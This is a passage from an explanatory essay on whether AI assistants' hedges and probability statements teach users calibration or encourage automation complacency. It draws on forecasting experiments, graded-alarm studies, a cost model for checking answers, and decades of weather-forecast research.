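Half of the participants finished the whole experiment within 48 minutes. The final test came straight after the phase with the AI, and the researchers did not test people again later or on anything other than blood cells. The participants were beginners, and all three displays came from one model with one level of accuracy. The result may not hold for experts, other subject areas or less accurate systems.

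The procedure also differed from ordinary chatbot use in ways that probably helped people learn. Participants gave a probability before they saw the AI's, and they could compare the two numbers 100 times in a row. The user who reads 730 hedged answers a year would need 50 days to see 100 of them. Those answers would cover many subjects and mostly use words such as "probably" instead of numbers, and the user would seldom have made a judgment first. The user has more opportunity to learn in a year than participants had in an hour, but may learn much less from each hedge.

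Participants may also have changed how they use the scale more than how certain they feel. Seeing an accurate AI give a probability of 70% could show a beginner that answers in the middle are acceptable. This distinction makes no difference to forecast scores, but it matters for epistemic habits, because someone who has only learned to use the scale may feel just as certain as before when there is no scale.

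Whether designers should deliberately soften an AI's stated certainty is a separate question, because people also use it to make decisions.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Using an AI can improve people's forecasts without teaching them to forecast. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six year-end quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the value of the dollar in roubles (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Participants could consult an AI assistant throughout.

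One group used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, with instructions to forecast like a "superforecaster", one of the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. The model was to start from how often similar events had happened, weigh the evidence on both sides, and give ranges to show uncertainty. A second group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. The third group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

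People with the careful assistant made errors 24% smaller on average than the third group's, and people with the overconfident one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two could be due to chance. This is surprising, because when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the careful one was closer on all six questions. For the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea, its forecast was off by 20% and the overconfident one's by 471%.

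One question strongly influenced this result. It asked about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, and some participants may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this finding needs confirmation.

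Even the smaller estimated improvements are large, but they do not show what people learned. Schoenegger and colleagues measured how far participants' estimates were from the truth while the assistant was available. They did not score how certain participants were on these questions or test participants later without the assistant. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it compares a strong assistant with a weak one.

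Schoenegger and colleagues describe an early tournament in which GPT-4 alone did significantly worse than the median forecast of a human crowd. By 2024, researchers could approach human accuracy by combining forecasts from several models or letting a model look up information. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters.

Schoenegger and colleagues expected that the human contribution might matter only for a time, as it had in chess. By their dating, a human could make the key difference to a chess machine's play between 1994 and 2004. As assistants improve, copying their forecasts becomes a better strategy, so a user's accuracy with the assistant becomes an even weaker measure of how well the user can judge alone.

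### What "learning to think in probabilities" has meant so far

Seeing an AI's probabilities has taught overconfident beginners to be less certain overall on one task for the rest of one session. This is an improvement because certainty affects decisions. Someone who is 90% sure of a tax rule may file without checking it, but may look it up if they are only 65% sure. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also cites evidence that better-calibrated people rely on AI more selectively and benefit more from its help.

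Experiments have not shown that people learn from an AI's probabilities which of their own beliefs are weak. In the study with artworks, people became better at telling cases apart when they learned about the subject. If an AI says "I'm not certain, because this rule changed last year", the user learns something about tax law that they could apply to the next question, which they can't get from a bare "70%". But in experiments by Steyvers's team, longer explanations only raised readers' trust, so researchers would have to test whether hedges with reasons teach people where to doubt.

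It is also unclear how far any new caution would spread. In the training studies, improvement carried over to some tasks but not to others. The analysts answered two kinds of questions about city populations, and those who improved most on one kind were no more likely to improve on the other. A user who learns from an assistant to say "probably" about medicines may remain just as certain about history.

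## When users leave the doubting to the machine

People may use hedges to decide when to doubt, and accept unhedged answers without much thought, even if hedges don't teach them which claims are weak. Some of this neglect is sensible, because checking takes time and most answers are right. The neglect becomes automation complacency when people watch a machine less closely than its errors warrant.

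### Steady machines and busy people

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the simulated aircraft for faults. They also had to notice when the system failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

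When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So they could spot the failures, but missed them when other work needed their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, also concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

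Chatbot users usually have other work too. For example, they may ask about a tax rule to finish a tax return. An assistant that has been right for weeks is a little like the constant automation. But unlike a pilot, who can see that something is wrong by looking at a gauge, a user can read a false answer closely and still miss the error. In the experiments by Steyvers's team, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Complacency towards a chatbot would therefore show up mainly as users skipping checks.

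The automation in the 1993 experiment did not indicate how likely it was to be wrong. Other researchers have tested alarms that do.

### What operators do with a weak warning

The closest equivalent in engineering to a hedging assistant is a graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, which has several levels that show how likely a fault is. An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Designers often make it very sensitive so that it misses nothing, but this produces many false alarms and operators begin to ignore it, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

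In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared an ordinary alarm with two graded ones by having 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals by subtracting three-digit numbers under time pressure, while an automatic control tested 100 containers of finished product. When it signalled a fault, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not check the signal.

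The three alarms were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave 68 signals. They differed only in how they labelled the signals. Students first practised on another 100 containers, and the researchers then told them how often each kind of signal was right.

| Alarm system | Signal | Chance of a fault | Signals given | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Alarm | 43% | 68 | 38 |
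| Three-stage | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Three-stage | Warning | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-stage | "Too high" | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Four-stage | "Probably too high" | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Four-stage | "Potentially too high" | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students who used graded alarms always responded to the strongest signal. With the four-stage system, they ignored all but one of the 34 containers labelled "potentially too high", although about six of these were faulty.

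Ignoring the 18% warnings was the right choice under the experiment's rules. Students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so a repair made sense only if a fault was more likely than not. If the penalty for a missed fault had been ten times the penalty for a needless repair, repairing would have made sense whenever the chance of a fault was above 1 in 11, or about 9%, which includes the 18% warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues did not vary the penalties, so their experiment can't show whether students would have adjusted to different ones.

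Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the ordinary one. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, as they did not reliably miss fewer faults. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have treated the weakest warning as an all-clear, which would reduce the four levels to two. A chatbot user could do the same by treating "I'm not sure" as a warning but ignoring "possibly".

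Unlike these students, chatbot users can usually check an answer. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, let half of their 60 participants look at a container's raw data before deciding. This option improved decisions about the containers with both ordinary and graded alarms. With the ordinary alarm, but not the graded one, it also made people worse at their other task by taking time and attention away from that task. Graded warnings can therefore help people check without neglecting the rest of their work, at least when a check takes only seconds.

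### When it pays to check only the hedged answers

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the check:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a check

Suppose, for simplicity, that a check takes 1 unit of effort and always finds any error, and that an undetected error leads to 20 units of extra effort. Checking is worthwhile if the answer has more than a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of being wrong.

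The user in the running example gets 3,650 answers a year, and 730 of them, or 20%, contain a hedge. Suppose 40% of the hedged answers and 2.5% of the others are wrong. The expected loss is then 0.40 × 20 = 8 for a hedged answer and 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 for an unhedged one, so only the hedged answers are worth checking.

The user checks only the 730 hedged answers and finds 292 errors. The user accepts the other 2,920 answers along with the 73 errors in them, which are a fifth of the year's 365 errors.

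If the same assistant gave no hedges, the user should check every answer. One answer in ten is wrong overall, so accepting one unchecked has an expected loss of 2, more than the cost of a check. Checking them all would cost 3,650 and find every error. With the hedges, the user spends 730 on checks and loses 1,460 to missed errors, a total of 2,190.

The hedges therefore leave the user better off, even though the user checks far less and accepts 73 errors they would otherwise have caught. To tell whether such a user is complacent, researchers would need to know how accurate the hedges are and how serious a mistake would be.

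Leaving the doubting to the assistant can be sensible when a question is about films but reckless when it is about drugs. If an error would be more than 40 times as bad as the trouble of checking, even an answer with a 2.5% chance of being wrong is worth checking.

### When the hedges get worse

Suppose the company releases a new version of the assistant that makes as many errors and hedges as often as before, but hedges more of its correct answers and fewer of its incorrect ones. The table shows a year's results for a user who still checks only hedged answers. Checking everything would cost 3,650 in every row.

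| Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong | Errors accepted (of 365) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% | 73 | 2,190 |
| 32% | 4.5% | 131 | 3,358 |
| 24% | 6.5% | 190 | 4,526 |
| 10% | 10% | 292 | 6,570 |

When 32% of hedged answers and 4.5% of unhedged answers are wrong, the user accepts many more errors, but checking only hedged answers is still the better policy. At 24% and 6.5%, the error rate for unhedged answers is above the 5% threshold, so the user should go back to checking everything. A user who still checks only hedged answers misses more than half of all errors. In the last row, the hedges are useless because hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be wrong.

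The user would have trouble noticing any of this, because they never check the unhedged answers. They do see that hedged answers are now wrong less often, 24% of the time instead of 40%, so they might reasonably think the assistant had improved and check even less.

Checking a few unhedged answers at random would show the user more accurately how often such answers are wrong. A user who checked one in ten would make 292 extra checks a year and find about 7 errors with the original hedges, or about 19 with hedges as poor as those in the third row. The difference is about one error a month, so the user could still take many months to notice it.

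Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, include this kind of occasional checking in a mathematical model of AI users and developers. They define trust as checking less often when each check has a cost. In one strategy, a user checks every time until the product has behaved well θ times in a row, and after that checks with probability p. If the user finds a problem, they return to checking every time. Over r uses of a safe product, the average cost of checking per use is:

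cost of a check × [θ + (r − θ) × p] / r

For 100 uses, with θ at 20 and p at 10%, this is 28% of the cost of checking every time.

In the model, users and developers gradually adopt the strategies that benefit them most. Safe products remain in wide use only if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of making a safe one, and if occasional checking isn't too burdensome for users. When users trust completely, developers can profit by passing risks on to them. Bashir and colleagues model safe and unsafe products, not hedges, and they have no data on how people behave. Still, users of a hedging assistant have a similar problem, because they can't react to changes in the product if they have stopped checking it.

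Real users also check less, and less effectively, than the calculation assumes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people did their own searches for only 34% of answers with first-person hedges. If the user in the example checked 34% of the hedged answers and none of the others, they would accept about 266 of the 365 errors, even with the original, accurate hedges.

Checks can also fail. A participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but answered only half of the questions correctly. If a check finds only half of the errors, it becomes worthwhile at a 10% chance of error instead of 5%.

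### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

Where an answer shows doubt may also affect how people check it. For the medical experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang randomly assigned 192 people to see an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, shading on doubtful words, or no sign of uncertainty. GPT-4o mini had written the eight answers in advance, four right and four wrong.

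The step-by-step display showed each answer as a diagram, with a central claim linked to arguments for and against it. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the assistant | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
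| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No display made people reliably more accurate. Shading individual words as a warning made people agree with the assistant more, even though half of its answers were wrong, possibly because shading a few words makes the others look safe. The increase was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

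Only the step-by-step display reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened fewer links and searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI for an answer (74.3% against 67.5%). They checked less even though they were less sure of their own answers. One of them explained that the tool already seemed to "summarize all key information".

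This could be complacency, but it could also be the selective checking that follows from the calculation. People who saw the step-by-step display opened links and searched more often when the assistant was wrong than when it was right, though the paper's figures for the size of the difference in link clicks are inconsistent. People who saw no uncertainty showed no reliable difference. So the display may have led to fewer but better-aimed checks, while accuracy stayed about the same.

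However, the display did not detectably save time, perhaps because people spent the time studying the diagram instead. Unlike the other displays, the diagram laid out arguments for and against the answer. People may have checked less because they thought they had already seen both sides, and the scores on each step may have had little effect on how much they checked.

The researchers did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect current models, which are often overconfident when wrong. More accurate scores might have helped people more. The average session lasted 24 minutes, so the experiment shows how people react to an unfamiliar display. They may behave differently after months of use.

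### Questioning the assistant in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for similar behaviour outside the laboratory. They collected 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from conversations people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted the users' replies. In 28.7%, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

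Hedges made little difference to whether users questioned an answer or accepted it. After hedged answers, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4% higher. For example, if users made 10 requests for every 100 acceptances after unhedged answers, they would make 11 after hedged ones.

The pattern was different in conversations that began with a request for technical help. In those, hedges were associated with slightly more requests for support (8%) and fewer disputes (14%). A user with broken code may take a hedge as an invitation to find out what is wrong.

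Biswas and Lin accounted for topic, answer length and the model used, but they could not randomly assign hedges. Assistants may hedge more on hard questions, where users might question the answer anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hedges caused even the small increase.

Biswas and Lin call a request for support "checking", but the user is asking the same assistant that gave the answer. If it repeats a mistake with more confidence, the user may end up worse off. The records also leave out checks that people made elsewhere. A user who looked up an answer in a textbook, found it correct and moved on would count as accepting it. The 28.7% therefore measures how often people openly question an assistant, and the rate of outside checking could be higher or lower.

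People questioned the assistant much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). The topic, the purpose of the first request and the position in the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the wording of the answer did, though neither predicted them well. This suggests that much of users' scepticism predates the conversation or depends on the task.

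Checking may also have been hard work. Only 1.3% of the answers included a written web address, though the saved records may have lost some links. A word search found that about 32% seemed to invoke research, reports, experts or another authority, or about 21% after correcting for its many false positives. When an answer mentions "research" without a link, the user has to find the research, so checking takes more effort and it is rational to check less.

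### What frequent users report

If complacency works as the flight experiments suggest, people who trust a chatbot more should check it less. *Verification Without Distrust* found no sign of this among 153 chatbot users, two thirds of whom used one every day. About 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and how strongly participants agreed was unrelated to how much they trusted the chatbot (a correlation of 0.01). After the researcher excluded five people who had given every item the same rating, the correlation was −0.12, which is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

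Asked in a survey what they always verify, 68% of users chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. This fits the idea that people decide what to check by the kind of output, since a wrong number can do more damage than a weak idea. But the answers were self-reported, mostly by young people studying or working in technical fields. They may know they are supposed to check and overstate how often they do.

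*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a small study from Germany, surveyed a changing group of students and staff at a technical university three times over six months. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the third. The table shows the share who thought they could check whether a solution was correct, including one produced by AI.

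| Type of problem | First survey (about 20 people) | Second survey (about 35) | Third survey (about 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

The samples are too small to support the researchers' interpretation of the final drop as a warning that reliance on AI may be outpacing people's ability to check it. For difficult problems, the figure fell from about 18 of 21 people in the first survey to about 15 of 22 in the third. Two random samples of those sizes would differ by at least that much about one time in six, even if nothing had changed.

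The samples were not random and did not contain the same people each time. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the third. There was no comparison group without AI. People reported whether they felt able to check, not whether they did. Someone who has spent six months finding subtle mistakes in AI answers may rate their ability lower because they have become more realistic.

On the hardest test problem in the study's third survey, 93.8% of ratings expressed confidence that the solution was correct, but only 47.8% of solutions were. But these percentages probably describe different groups. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated its solution, and 93.8% matches 15 people out of 16, while 47.8% matches 11 out of 23.

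In the third survey, 96% of participants still used the internet to solve problems. The most common approach to hard problems was to think first, then search the internet, then ask ChatGPT. The share of participants using this approach rose from 14% to 39%. Searching first gives people something to compare ChatGPT's answer with, though the study did not record whether they did so. The study also did not measure how often ChatGPT hedged, so it can't link any of these changes to hedges.

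### Whether people stop noticing warnings

Users might also respond less to hedges because they have seen so many, an effect called habituation. Unlike the cry wolf effect, in which people ignore a warning because it has often been wrong, habituation can weaken the response even to a warning that has been accurate.

A user who gets 3,650 answers a year sees the notice under the chat window with every one. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested how people respond to such notices. Each of 52 people read about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in a banner at the top or at the end in small or bold type. For each text, people rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

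The average was 3.40 for texts with bold disclaimers, 3.26 for banners, 3.23 for small type and 3.12 for no disclaimer, and the differences could be due to chance. Among texts about AI, those with banners scored 3.11 and those with no disclaimer scored 3.12. Todkar takes this as a sign that people had learned to overlook notices at the top of the screen.

The study doesn't establish that repetition makes disclaimers less effective, because it did not compare people who had seen few disclaimers with people who had seen many. The ratings are also doubtful, since people reported being moderately influenced by disclaimers that weren't there. Disclaimers may fail for reasons unrelated to repetition. One participant said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

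Hedges that vary with the answer should resist habituation better than a standing notice does. The user in the example sees a hedge in a fifth of answers, in varying words and often inside the sentence they are reading. They can skip a notice at the edge of the screen without missing anything, but it's harder to skip "probably" in "the deadline is probably 31 January". Some hedges, such as a stock line telling the user to consult a doctor at the end of every medical answer, are closer to a standing notice.

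Users also lose less by ignoring a standing notice, because it doesn't show which answers need checking. If they stop noticing accurate hedges, they lose the information that made selective checking worthwhile. In the example, a user who checked nothing would accept all 365 errors, at a cost of 7,300, twice the cost of checking every answer.

A long experiment could separate habituation from the cry wolf effect. Researchers would give one group accurate hedges and another randomly placed ones, then record how often each group checked hedged answers over several months. If checking declined only in the group with random hedges, people would have learned that those hedges were useless. If it also declined in the group with accurate hedges, habituation would be a likely cause, especially if checking recovered when the researchers changed the wording of the hedges.

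## What decades of probability forecasts did for the public and for forecasters

Weather forecasts are the longest-running example of hedged advice that people receive every day. American news media began reporting the probability of rain in 1965. Someone who has read one forecast a day since then has seen more than 22,000, about 30 times the 730 hedged answers that the user in the running example reads in a year.

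Numbers were meant to be clearer than the words forecasters had used before. Stallard noted in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that some forecasters said "chance" when they meant 50%, while others meant less than 20%.

### How good the forecasts have been

People could learn little from badly calibrated rain probabilities. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked 1.4 million forecasts from the US National Weather Service against two years of records from 734 weather stations. The forecasts were slightly too low. In the cooler half of the year, next-day probabilities averaged 20.1%, and rain or snow fell 21.8% of the time. The largest gap was for forecasts three days ahead in the warmer half, which averaged 15.8%, but the actual frequency was 21.9%. The method may explain part of this, because the Weather Service's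 website left out 0% and most 10% forecasts, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

Most of the individual percentages failed a strict test of calibration, but a sample this large makes even small errors detectable. If forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain 10,000 times, they would fail the test unless it rained on about 28.8% to 31.2% of those occasions.

The forecasts also had good resolution. Bickel and colleagues calculated a skill score, which compares a forecaster with someone who always states the average frequency of rain:

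Skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

For next-day forecasts in the cooler half of the year, the Brier score was 0.090 and uncertainty was 0.170, so skill was about 0.47. Resolution was roughly ten times as large as the calibration error.

The Weather Channel did less well. Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than always stating the average, and an earlier study found that it avoided giving a probability of 50%. But people who relied on the Weather Service's forecasts for the next few days had decades of fairly trustworthy probabilities to learn from.

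### What people take "30%" to mean

A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means it rains on about three out of ten days with similar conditions. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities to choose between this meaning and two wrong ones, that it will rain for 30% of the day or in 30% of the region.

In New York, about two thirds of 103 people chose the correct meaning. In each of the four European cities, between a fifth and a third did, and the most common answer was "30% of the time". The media had used rain probabilities since 1975 in Amsterdam (117 people) and since the late 1980s in Berlin (219 people). In Milan (203 people) the probabilities appeared only on the internet, and in Athens (108 people) the mass media didn't use them at all.

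Gigerenzer and colleagues found only weak evidence that exposure alone teaches people what a rain probability means. After 27 years of forecasts, people in Amsterdam did not do clearly better than people in Athens, and only New York's results fitted the idea. The researchers also calculated the share of each person's life spent where public forecasts gave rain probabilities. People with a higher share were more likely to choose the correct meaning, but the correlation was only 0.2, so exposure accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Even that may overstate the effect of exposure, because the calculation pooled all five cities and New Yorkers could have differed from Europeans for other reasons.

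One such reason is that people in some countries had seen the percentages without an explanation, or with a wrong one. The Dutch weather service's website explained them with a table that mixed up how sure the forecaster was with how much of the country would get rain. German newspapers and radio stations rarely explained them. In Italy, a meteorologist said that journalists turned percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

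The wording of the question matters too. In 1980, after 15 years of public probability forecasts, Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students, a similar question with different options. Only 39% chose the official meaning, a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the area. More of them, 56%, chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, an option the later survey did not offer, and 3% chose "30% of the time". New York's two-thirds share might have been lower if people there had been given the Oregon options.

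Even specialists can find a probability of rain hard to explain. Connecticut Public (2014) interviewed a Weather Service social scientist who studied how people interpret forecasts, and she was not sure how to interpret a 20% chance of rain.

These misunderstandings may not matter much for everyday decisions. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how likely rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour-long errand. The average threshold was 55.9% among those who chose the correct meaning, 53.5% among those who chose "30% of the time" and 50.6% among those who chose "30% of the region". People can learn to take an umbrella at 60% and leave it at home at 10% without knowing what the percentage refers to.

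An assistant's "70% sure" is similarly ambiguous, since a reader could take it to mean that 70% of the statements in the answer are right. Neither survey tested whether years of forecasts had made people better calibrated about their own beliefs, so neither can show whether the public learned to think in probabilities more generally.

### Decisions with and without a stated probability

Experiments on how people use probabilities are more encouraging. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), 304 students managed road maintenance in a simulated town for 120 winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $6,000. The best policy was therefore to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about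 17%. Students learned the actual temperature after each decision and could win a few real dollars.

LeClerc randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of forecast. One group saw only the temperature. The other three also saw either the probability of freezing, that probability as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a computer's advice on whether to salt. Forecasts missed the actual temperature by an average of 3.3°F on half of the days and 6.5°F on the other half. The table shows how much more each decision cost, on average, than the best choice given the probabilities.

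| What students saw | Accurate forecasts, seen first | Less accurate forecasts, seen second | Accurate forecasts, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | $179 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | $169 |
| Temperature and probability | $91 | $355 | $165 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | $165 |

Among students who saw the accurate forecasts first, those given probabilities or frequencies made better decisions, and their decisions worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. Students given neither responded to the larger errors by salting roads less often, although the risk of ice had risen.

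Some students saw the less accurate forecasts first. When their forecasts improved, they still made worse decisions than students who had started with the accurate ones, and stated probabilities no longer gave them a reliable advantage. They also trusted the accurate forecasts less, rating them 2.36 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.86 among students who saw them first. If hedges work the same way, someone whose assistant gives poor answers in the first weeks may benefit less from its hedges later, even if its answers improve.

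Students who saw the chance of freezing as a percentage made better decisions overall than students who saw only the temperature, because they wasted less salt on safe nights and salted more often when the risk was high. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, they wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the temperature-only group. Those who described using a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the best level. Seeing a low percentage may have reassured them, much as a weak warning reassured the students running the simulated chemical plant.

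### Missed forecasts and false alarms

In LeClerc's experiment, students trusted forecasts that stated the uncertainty more than forecasts that gave only the temperature. Among students who saw the accurate forecasts first, trust ratings averaged 2.58 with probabilities and 2.82 with frequencies, compared with 2.14 for the temperature alone. Trust fell when the forecasts got worse, and there was no reliable sign that it fell less among students who saw probabilities, even though a forecast of a 20% chance of rain, unlike one of "no rain", allows for rain.

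Repeated false alarms are a harder test of whether people will follow advice. In the first experiment, the computer usually advised salting because ice was so expensive. In the more accurate half, about 60% of these warnings came before nights that stayed above freezing. Students followed the advice for an average of three days before first abandoning it.

LeClerc ran another experiment with 388 students, which he and Susan Joslyn published as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). Failing to salt before a freeze now cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Almost all the students received advice from the computer, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability. The table shows the expected cost per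 decision and trust on a six-point scale.

| Computer advises salting from | False alarms, as a share of warnings | Cost, advice only | Cost, advice and probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

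Students trusted the forecasts somewhat more when there were fewer false alarms, but showing them the probability improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Students who saw a probability alongside the most alarmist advice made decisions about as good as those of students who got the best advice without a probability. Students given neither advice nor probabilities had an average cost of $1,084, the same as those given only the most alarmist advice.

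The false-alarm rate varied only between 53% and 68%, so a greater reduction might have had a larger effect. The participants were also students playing a game, and evidence from real warnings is mixed. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings prompt less action over time when a hazard has many false alarms, but that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open. LeClerc cites a hurricane study in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again.

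### What forecasters do with statistical guidance

Professional forecasters receive hedged advice too. Since January 1972, US forecasters have had rain probabilities from Model Output Statistics, a statistical system that converts the output of weather models into local forecasts. *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service* (Dallavalle, 2020) reports that these probabilities replaced ones that forecasters at a national centre had produced by judgment.

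The forecasters who receive this guidance can be well calibrated themselves. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from US programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. But if the guidance is also well calibrated, a forecaster's calibration does not prove good judgment, because the forecaster could have copied the guidance. Comparing forecasters with their guidance is more informative.

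In the 1960s, before the statistical system, local forecasters did better than the guidance from a central office. According to Weather Bureau figures for forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, local forecasters improved on average climate frequencies by 21%, compared with 14% for the guidance. Their forecasts also improved after they had seen the guidance, so they were combining it with their own knowledge.

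A decade later, a senior Weather Service scientist feared that this was ending. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned of "meteorological cancer", by which he meant the gradual spread of forecasters who accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home. He thought managers encouraged this, because they usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right. Snellman also quoted a retired British meteorologist who wondered whether new forecasters, who no longer held daily discussions of the weather map, gained the same insight into the atmosphere.

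The evidence of decline was weak. In the western United States, forecasters' lead over the guidance had narrowed since 1972, but mainly because the guidance was improving. Forecasts for Chicago got slightly worse over six years and then improved, but Snellman admitted that this could have had several causes.

As a remedy, his office began in December 1975 to calculate how much each local office's Brier score improved on the guidance, rank the offices, and send them the results every week. That winter the forecasters' lead widened again, and for the later forecast periods it was larger than ever. Snellman credited the scoring, which gave forecasters a reason to look for the guidance's mistakes. But the evidence covers only one winter, with no unscored region for comparison, and some of the top office's success may have come from its constant access to satellite films.

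*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, a 2014 study by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, compared forecasters at a US national centre with weather models in predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. Over two decades, the forecasters did 20% to 40% better than two American models, but from 2008 to 2012 they did only 5% to 15% better than a stronger European one. That smaller lead nearly doubled over the five years, which suggests that they were learning when to depart from the European model.

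Human forecasters could not beat the best automated forecasts, which combined many model runs and corrected the models' usual errors. In 2012 the two were about equally good at predicting an inch of rain, but the automated forecasts were better at predicting maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead.

Forecasters still seemed to know when a weaker statistical forecast was badly wrong. Changing its temperature by only a few degrees reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15%. Novak and colleagues cite a warning that this ability could fade as automation increases, but they didn't test whether it does. Their data end in 2012 and so don't show what forecasters add to newer guidance.

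### How an assistant's user differs

Forecasters and people who read forecasts face the same type of question repeatedly, and soon learn the answer each time. The user in the running example rarely has either advantage.

| | Person who reads the forecast | Forecaster | User of a hedging assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will it rain here tomorrow? | Rain and temperature at known places | Medicines, tax, history, code |
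| Outcome | The next day | Within days | Known for about one answer in twenty |
| Own probability | Usually none | Stated every time | Usually none |
| Score | None | Weekly, in Snellman's programme | None |

Someone who sees a "30%" forecast on one day in ten can compare it with the weather about 36 times a year. The assistant's user sees the outcomes of about as many hedged answers, but those answers cover four subjects and their hedges vary in strength.

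The European survey results suggest that seeing many forecasts and soon learning the outcomes is not enough to teach people what a probability means. Forecasters also have to commit to a number of their own, and Snellman's forecasters were told how their numbers compared with the guidance. His programme changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Like forecasters, people who use an AI assistant to write code can get quick feedback, because they see when the code breaks. But those who fix the fault and move on usually haven't predicted whether the code would work, so they have no forecast to compare with the result.

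## What users can do once the aid is removed

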